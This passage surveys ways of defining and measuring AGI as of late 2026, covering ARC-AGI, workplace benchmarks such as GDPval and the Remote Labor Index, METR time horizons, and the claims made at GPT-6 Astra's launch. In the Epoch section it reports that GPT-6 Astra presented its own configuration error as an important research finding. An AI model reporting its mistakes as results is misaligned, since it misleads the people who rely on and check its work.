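The framework came out in March 2026 without a full set of tests, because Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for some faculties but large gaps for others. The day they announced the paper, they opened a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to fill the five largest gaps, which were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design tests and try them on leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of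 the four best overall.

One entry tested planning through staff scheduling. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the entrant's write-up, describes how a program generated problems with between 105 and 3,360 shifts to fill. Conventional software calculated the best possible schedule for each, so a model could get partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score across all the models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The best models of that spring differed in how well they coped with size:

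| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on small and medium problems but well behind on large ones, so the ranking depends on which sizes the testers include. A computer can generate new problems endlessly, so models can't memorize the answers. But the scores compare a model's schedule with the best possible one, not with schedules made by people. Few adults could fill 3,360 shifts well by hand, so a score of 53.8 might be far above the human median.

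Turn Bench, a winner in the executive functions category, uses simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two creators, describes two sets of them. In one set, the player gathers resources or builds a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and a good player notices and switches plans. In one run, a Claude Haiku model called it a critical mistake to have wasted five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, but kept building. The other set resembles a Pokémon battle in which the player must discover which creatures beat which.

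All five people who tried the battle games found them easy, which suggests that the games reveal a real weakness in the models that struggled, but five people are far too few to calculate a percentile. The creator also cautions that a score reflects the wording of the instructions as well as the model's ability, and that no one has shown that success in these games predicts success at useful work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to their performance at work, but there is little comparable evidence for language models.

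The same creator also considered a betting game for metacognition. A model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does next, so the game tests whether the model acts on its confidence. Suppose a model gains $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer. To maximize its expected winnings, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. By changing the amounts, testers can work out how confident the model is and compare this with how often it is right.

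In November 2026, Google DeepMind released another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts for testing reliability. Kelly (2026), who also worked on the cognitive framework, announced it in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the benchmark tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, and a second competition offers $50,000 to people who find more tasks that leading models get wrong.

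Reliability matters for a cognitive profile too, because variation between tries makes the profile less certain. But the benchmark doesn't show where any model falls in the human range on the ten faculties.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a full profile of a real system. The three profiles in the paper by Burnell and colleagues are of hypothetical systems. Profiling a real system would require private, independently checked tests for all ten faculties and a large, representative group of adults to take them. The competition produced candidate tests for five faculties, and anyone can play at least one of the winners, Turn Bench, online. Google DeepMind says it is working with academics on private tests.

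## ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

Learning is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's profile. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had earlier given it a much larger role. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. In his view, a system's performance on a task its developers knew about in advance shows very little about its intelligence, because they can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

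### How developers buy skill

A person who plays excellent chess is probably intelligent, because they must have used general abilities to learn the game. Many researchers in the 1970s thought the same would be true of machines, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could do very little besides play chess. Chollet argues that its play showed the intelligence of its engineers rather than its own.

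Developers can give a program skill by programming in the answers or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen in a video game together with a good move, then handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning the next one. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

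In Chollet's terms, a company that trained a robot only to build the model Ferrari on Barnett's list would also have bought its pass.

### Skill relative to preparation

Chollet's definition compares what a system achieves with what it had to work with. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

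*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts the task. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is high if the simplest method that works in practice would fail in the test, so the system has to go beyond what it has seen. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value.

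Suppose two players practice an unfamiliar card game for the same 100 games and end up equally good, but the first learned everything it needed in ten games and the second needed all 100. Chollet would count only ten games of experience for the first player, since it learned nothing from the other 90. If both began with prior knowledge worth another ten games, the denominator is 20 for the first player and 110 for the second. The first player therefore scores 5.5 times as high, although the two would do equally well on a test of final skill. A third player who already knew the game would score close to zero, however well it played, because it had nothing left to work out.

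The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. For example, a system's priors are the share of the task's shortest solution program that the system already contains. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide for designing tests and does not claim it is the only valid definition.

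Chollet's definition also sets no threshold for AGI, because he treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since added one by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Two generations of grid puzzles

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is meant to give people and machines roughly equal priors and experience. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks contain no words and require only small numbers, simple geometry, and ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist.

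People found the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest. The best program in a 2020 contest scored about 20 percent, and progress was slow until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75 percent, as The Decoder reports.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. A typical task took people about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third version. AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 much sooner than on the first version. The winning contest entry scored 24 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

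The foundation suspects that these gains came partly from training on puzzles like ARC's, whether or not developers intended it. Developers can have a model generate puzzles in the ARC style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the real test puzzles would be unfamiliar. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a run by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colors, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's color code. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, but the run doesn't show how much this raised its score.

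### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

One of the games resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer might press each key to see what moves, bump into a guard, lose some progress, and begin to suspect that the aim is to get past the patrols. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they ran a million random moves to check that a player could not beat the later levels by luck.

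Twenty-five of the environments are public. Another 110 are private, half for testing commercial models and half for the foundation's contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so training on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

### How people set the standard

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and a 30-minute limit. Half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people completed every level.

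The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The figure reflects how the foundation chose the games and isn't an average human score. A game that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, although six or more people completed many of the games. A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between 100 percent for people and less than 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to produce a striking result. That is too harsh, because a test of what machines lack has to use tasks that people can do, and the foundation publishes its selection rule.

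The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number that people took. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI needs *a* actions, which is at least as many, its score for the level is:

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score for a level is the square of the baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI takes. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a level the AI doesn't complete counts as zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

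At first the baseline was the second-best human result on each level. In April the foundation switched to the median, explaining in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that a single unusually efficient run should not set the standard. It also began giving a little extra credit for beating the baseline, which can offset a weaker result on another level in the same game, though no total can exceed 100 percent. The median covers only people who completed the level, so on a hard level that most people gave up on, it reflects a better player than the typical member of the public.

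### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.50 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent. These scores are low even given the harsh scoring. If each game had five levels, a model would score 0.5 percent by completing only the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as people took. The easier baseline made little difference. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published two weeks after the change, ARC Prize gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 percent.

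In July, OpenAI argued that the test setup was lowering its models' scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harness that let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories to make them fit. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

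ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on 3 September. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

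The standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. A model carries forward only the notes it has written from one move to the next. The adapter uses the same two memory features as OpenAI's July harness.

Raising the reasoning effort mostly improved Astra's scores in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game. ARC Prize also found that on games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used roughly half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

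The right figure depends on the question. The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter is the closer match for comparing how quickly Astra and people learn a new game. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions too.

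The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for relying on the higher figure when it declared the start of the AGI era. The headline overstates the harness's role, because the best score without the adapter still rose from under 1 percent in the spring to 62.7 percent in September.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the human median on 96 percent of levels. On average it needed 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. The main score is capped at 100 percent, so it doesn't reflect most of this advantage.

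This result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Astra may have managed this by keeping notes in a compact code of its own, which recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its next moves. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote software for individual games, such as three programs for the maze with the guards, one to find routes, one for combat and one to predict the patrols.

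Newer models have scored higher still. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent in the standard harness in results that the foundation released on 4 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap between the two setups, scoring 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one.

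### What counting actions leaves out

The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience, but Chollet's formula also includes priors. A system trained on thousands of imitation games could need very few actions in a new one and still be a slow learner by his definition. About five months passed between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's results, long enough to generate many such games. ARC Prize reports no sign that OpenAI did this, and the private games are a real safeguard because they differ from the public ones. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula.

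The score also does not include the cost of a run, and on cost people were still far ahead in September. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions time, energy and computation as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection, that the approach risks defining general intelligence too narrowly, around a particular class of abstract puzzle. Some results from the 2026 contest support this. A model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best general-purpose models of late 2025, had scored 37.6 percent on the test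 a year earlier, but these similar scores don't show that the two models were about equally intelligent.

Contestants can also build much of the required problem-solving ability into the software around a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It uses an openly available language model and ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The system tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It learns each game from scratch, as Chollet's definition requires. But Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, so the system's efficiency is partly due to the people who built it for this test.

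The ARC-AGI foundation replies that its tests have tracked something important. The *ARC-AGI-3* report points out that language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years even as they grew larger, and that scores rose when reasoning models arrived, which went on to make AI coding tools far more useful. That is a good record, although it is only one case. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that success on the test predicts success elsewhere. He compared his hopes for it to the earlier hope that progress in chess would lead to broad intelligence.

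Even a perfect measure of learning might not cover everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, supports Chollet's definition but questions whether an idea as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning. A system that learned any new game in ten moves but knew no history, law or medicine would do well by his definition, but it would still need a long education before it could do most jobs.

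### After saturation

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but stands by its warning at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. Their format is small and fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. A person starting a business has none of these advantages. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and these games are a small sample of such skills.

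The foundation says that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it must replace them as AI improves. The definition stays fixed while the test changes, but it is unclear when the series should end. The natural stopping point would be when designers can no longer find tasks that people learn easily and AI does not, though that might also mean the designers had run out of ideas.

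According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test will focus on invention, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Until now the foundation has accepted only tasks that at least two ordinary people could do without training. That rule may be hard to keep for invention, since few people can come up with an original idea during a 90-minute session.

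## Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI bases its definition of AGI on usefulness at work, which a system may lack even if it learns unfamiliar games quickly. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In April 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August.

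Nilsson's employment test had already counted the paid jobs that machines could do. Other organizations have since adopted versions of OpenAI's wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require work "at or above human level", so a system that only equals people would qualify. They say their definition concerns how well a system performs tasks, not whether it transforms the economy.

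### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

The Charter gives no way to calculate what the phrase describes, and anyone who tried would first have to choose which jobs to count. Plumbing and nursing are plainly valuable, so a system without a body might fail however well it handled contracts and spreadsheets. Raising one's own children is also valuable, but any total based on wages would exclude it.

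In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) excludes physical work by defining AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI by this definition, but admits that the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

The next choice is how to weight the jobs. Here is an invented economy of 100 workers:

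| Kind of work | Workers | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and cleaning | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Office work | 30 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |
| Specialist work | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

A system that outperforms all office workers and specialists, but can't do cleaning or care work, covers 40 percent of workers and 69 percent of pay. It does "most" of the work only if work is measured by pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose pay as the measure for his "Economic Turing Test", which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the work. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Others set a much higher threshold. The forecasting panel, for example, uses 90 percent of tasks.

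Weighting by pay means that a system's success could lower its score. If the system did office work for almost nothing, the price of office work would collapse, and care and cleaning would make up a larger share of total pay. Fixing the weights at a particular date would solve this, but the definition would then measure AI against a past economy.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject weights based on the whole economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the best models, so they test areas such as chip design, law and finance and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 percent. The benchmark is a reasonable way to track the strongest models, but a system could get full marks and still be unable to do most of the work in the economy.

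"Outperform humans" is just as vague. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person or one chosen at random. The Charter's definition also leaves out cost. A system that kept a shop's accounts perfectly for $1 million a year would outperform the bookkeeper, but it would be too expensive for the shop to use.

"Highly autonomous" presumably allows a system to need some supervision, since employees have managers too, but limits how much. A trainee lawyer whose drafts a partner reads is doing valuable work, but a trainee whose drafts all have to be rewritten is mostly adding to the partner's work.

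### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition because their contract depended on it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the arrangement that followed, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

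In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this requirement was in addition to a test much like the Charter's, so the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

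The figure makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full. But it is less precise than it looks, because the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so someone might have to judge a forecast instead of reading an annual report. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit, since a company's profit depends on its sales staff, prices and competitors as well as its product.

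In October 2025 the companies revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which was due to expire by 2030 in any case. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. Less money therefore depended on the decision than under the original clause, though still a great deal. In the announcement, Microsoft did not name the experts or the test they would use.

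A further amendment on 27 April 2026 removed most of the reason to consult the panel. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The companies had replaced a disputed threshold with fixed dates, so the published payment terms didn't depend on whether OpenAI's president was right when he said in September that AGI had arrived.

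### Ng's remote worker

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks businesses justify claims of imminent AGI by lowering the standard for it without saying so. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that is closer to what the public expects AGI to be.

The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call center operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

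A surprise job is hard to prepare for, so Ng's test is less vulnerable to contamination than a fixed set of questions. Several days of training and feedback also show whether a system can remember a correction from the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. A person does the same job, which provides a human baseline.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges the test needs. An AI that passed as a call center operator might fail as a bookkeeper, so passing for one job would be weak evidence that it could do "most" work. A test of 50 jobs would be much more convincing, but it would require paying 50 professionals for several days each and finding judges who understood every job. Ng would welcome a competition that every AI failed, because it would reduce hype and make a collapse in investment less likely.

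### Blind comparisons with professionals

Most researchers have tested smaller pieces of work. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It chose nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP, then selected 44 occupations within them that involve mostly digital work and whose workers earn large total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the finished product.

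Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the human one without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, at just under 48 percent. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

The system is better than a professional on many of these tasks, but its score of 83 percent includes ties, so two equally good workers would score above 50 percent against each other. The score also doesn't show how bad the losing answers are. A care plan that loses because it is wordy counts the same as one that loses because it gives the wrong dose, which is a much more serious fault.

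OpenAI also reported that models did the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as the experts, at about one-hundredth of the cost. Those estimates cover only the time and cost of running the model, not the time people spend checking and correcting its work.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on GDPval and similar tests to be more useful in practice. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. OpenAI has been collecting more such tasks. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, it hired people from various occupations to supply tasks modeled on those they had done in full-time jobs, as a human baseline for newer models.

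### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses complete projects that clients had paid for. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the index's 240 projects, which cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000, an average of about $600 each.

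Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main result is the *automation rate*, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

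The testers tried hard to get good results from the models, giving each one up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. The budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, was well below the average price of the human work, so quality is a bigger obstacle than cost on this index.

The two tests can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 percent of its GDPval comparisons, but the model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent. Part of the reason is that the index has many projects in 3D design, video and audio, which language models handle less well than documents. Another part is that a client wants every file to be right. If either figure is used to decide whether GPT-5.2 can do "most economically valuable work", the answer depends on which test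 was chosen.

Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models, then had it grade newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Spotting the mismatch required inspecting the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that the AI workers lack.

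### The length of task a system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human time. Its researchers give AI agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

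Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A model's time horizon falls sharply as the required reliability rises. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the same curve to 99 percent would give about seven seconds. METR doesn't have enough data to trust the curve that far, but an employer who needs near-certain results can't rely on the 50 percent figure.

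In February 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The range is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The problem gets worse as newer models handle longer tasks, because testing a horizon of several weeks means paying skilled people to work for several weeks on each task.

METR's human testers were usually new to the code, so their completion times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who has worked on it for years. A "five-hour task" might take that employee one hour.

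The method may not work at all outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) also contrast their results with METR's. They collected more than 17,000 worker evaluations of AI performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found that AI already performed well and was improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. A time horizon is therefore best read as a measure of software work, and a definition of AGI that relied on it would need separate evidence for other kinds of work.

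### Epoch AI's own staff work

*How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his regular tasks. Because the tasks were his own, he knew what good work looked like. One was to analyze data and write an article about it. The article looked fine at first, but he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5 percent chance of doing the task well enough by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

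Epoch later turned this into a larger test, in which staff grade AI work by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues warn that 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

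Some of the failures were errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after studying many examples of Epoch's graphics. However, Epoch had to drop a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

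In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The two leading models scored about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so the index did not reflect the 17-point difference in their performance on Epoch's work. Work at a small research organization does not represent work across the economy, and a test at a hospital or a haulage company might rank the models differently.

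### Winning the tasks and losing the job

Suppose a building firm replaces its payroll clerk with an AI system that beats experienced clerks in 80 percent of blind comparisons. In those comparisons, the system received complete timesheets and a clear instruction. At the firm, a bricklayer called Dana went part-time on the 12th and told the site manager, who mentioned it to the old clerk over lunch. Nobody tells the system, so it uses the wrong hours to calculate Dana's pay, although its arithmetic is correct.

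The tasks also depend on one another. Dana's pay determines her tax, the tax goes into a report to the government, and the total decides how much the firm must have in the bank on Friday. Suppose a month's payroll has 30 such steps and the system gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will complete a month without a mistake only 40 percent of the time. If it caught and fixed nine out of ten of its own mistakes, that would rise to 91 percent. Checking improves the result far more than a small gain in skill at each step would, but a test that grades each piece of work separately barely measures checking. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment went wrong in this way, when the model treated its own error as a result.

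Someone also has to be responsible for the payroll. When the pay is wrong, a clerk apologizes to Dana, corrects the tax report and remembers to ask about hours the next month. The site manager could do this and review every payment, but if the review takes two days a month and the clerk's job took three, the system saves one day a month.

The system could still have a substantial economic effect. A firm with three clerks might keep one to ask about the hours and handle complaints, and use the system for the calculations. Two jobs would disappear even though the system couldn't do all of any clerk's job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that junior lawyers learn by drafting memos, so if AI drafts them, firms may stop hiring the people who would have become senior lawyers. A definition based on whole jobs would reflect these changes late, but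 under one based on tasks, a system would count as AGI while most people were still employed.

### Profit without generality

One objection to an economic definition is that narrow technology can also make a great deal of money. Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, largely from phones, and nobody thinks the iPhone is generally intelligent. A profit test could also miss AGI that does exist. If several companies built equally good AGI and competed on price, or one of them gave it away, it might never earn anybody $100 billion.

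Measuring the work itself avoids some of these problems but not all. In 1800 most American workers were in farming, and machines such as tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work. If the Charter's definition used a list of jobs fixed in 1800, today's farm machinery might count as AGI. A collection of specialist programs could also satisfy the Charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, just as it could pass Nilsson's test. Ng's surprise assignments are a better safeguard, because such a collection has no program for a job that its makers didn't foresee.

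Defenders of economic definitions can reply that most people were never worried or excited about generality. A government planning for unemployment needs to know how much work machines can do and at what price, and it makes little difference to a payroll clerk who loses their job whether one program replaced them or 40 did. This is a good reason to measure AI's effect on work directly, but a weaker reason to call the result AGI, because the government would need the same figures if the 40 programs were all narrow.

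## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

In September 2026 two of the AI industry's best-known executives said that AGI had arrived, which provided a real system to judge by all these definitions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organizations. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a model that works directly inside other software, for example by laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

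### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he now thought it had come in bits and pieces, and that calling Astra the first AGI would be "reasonable".

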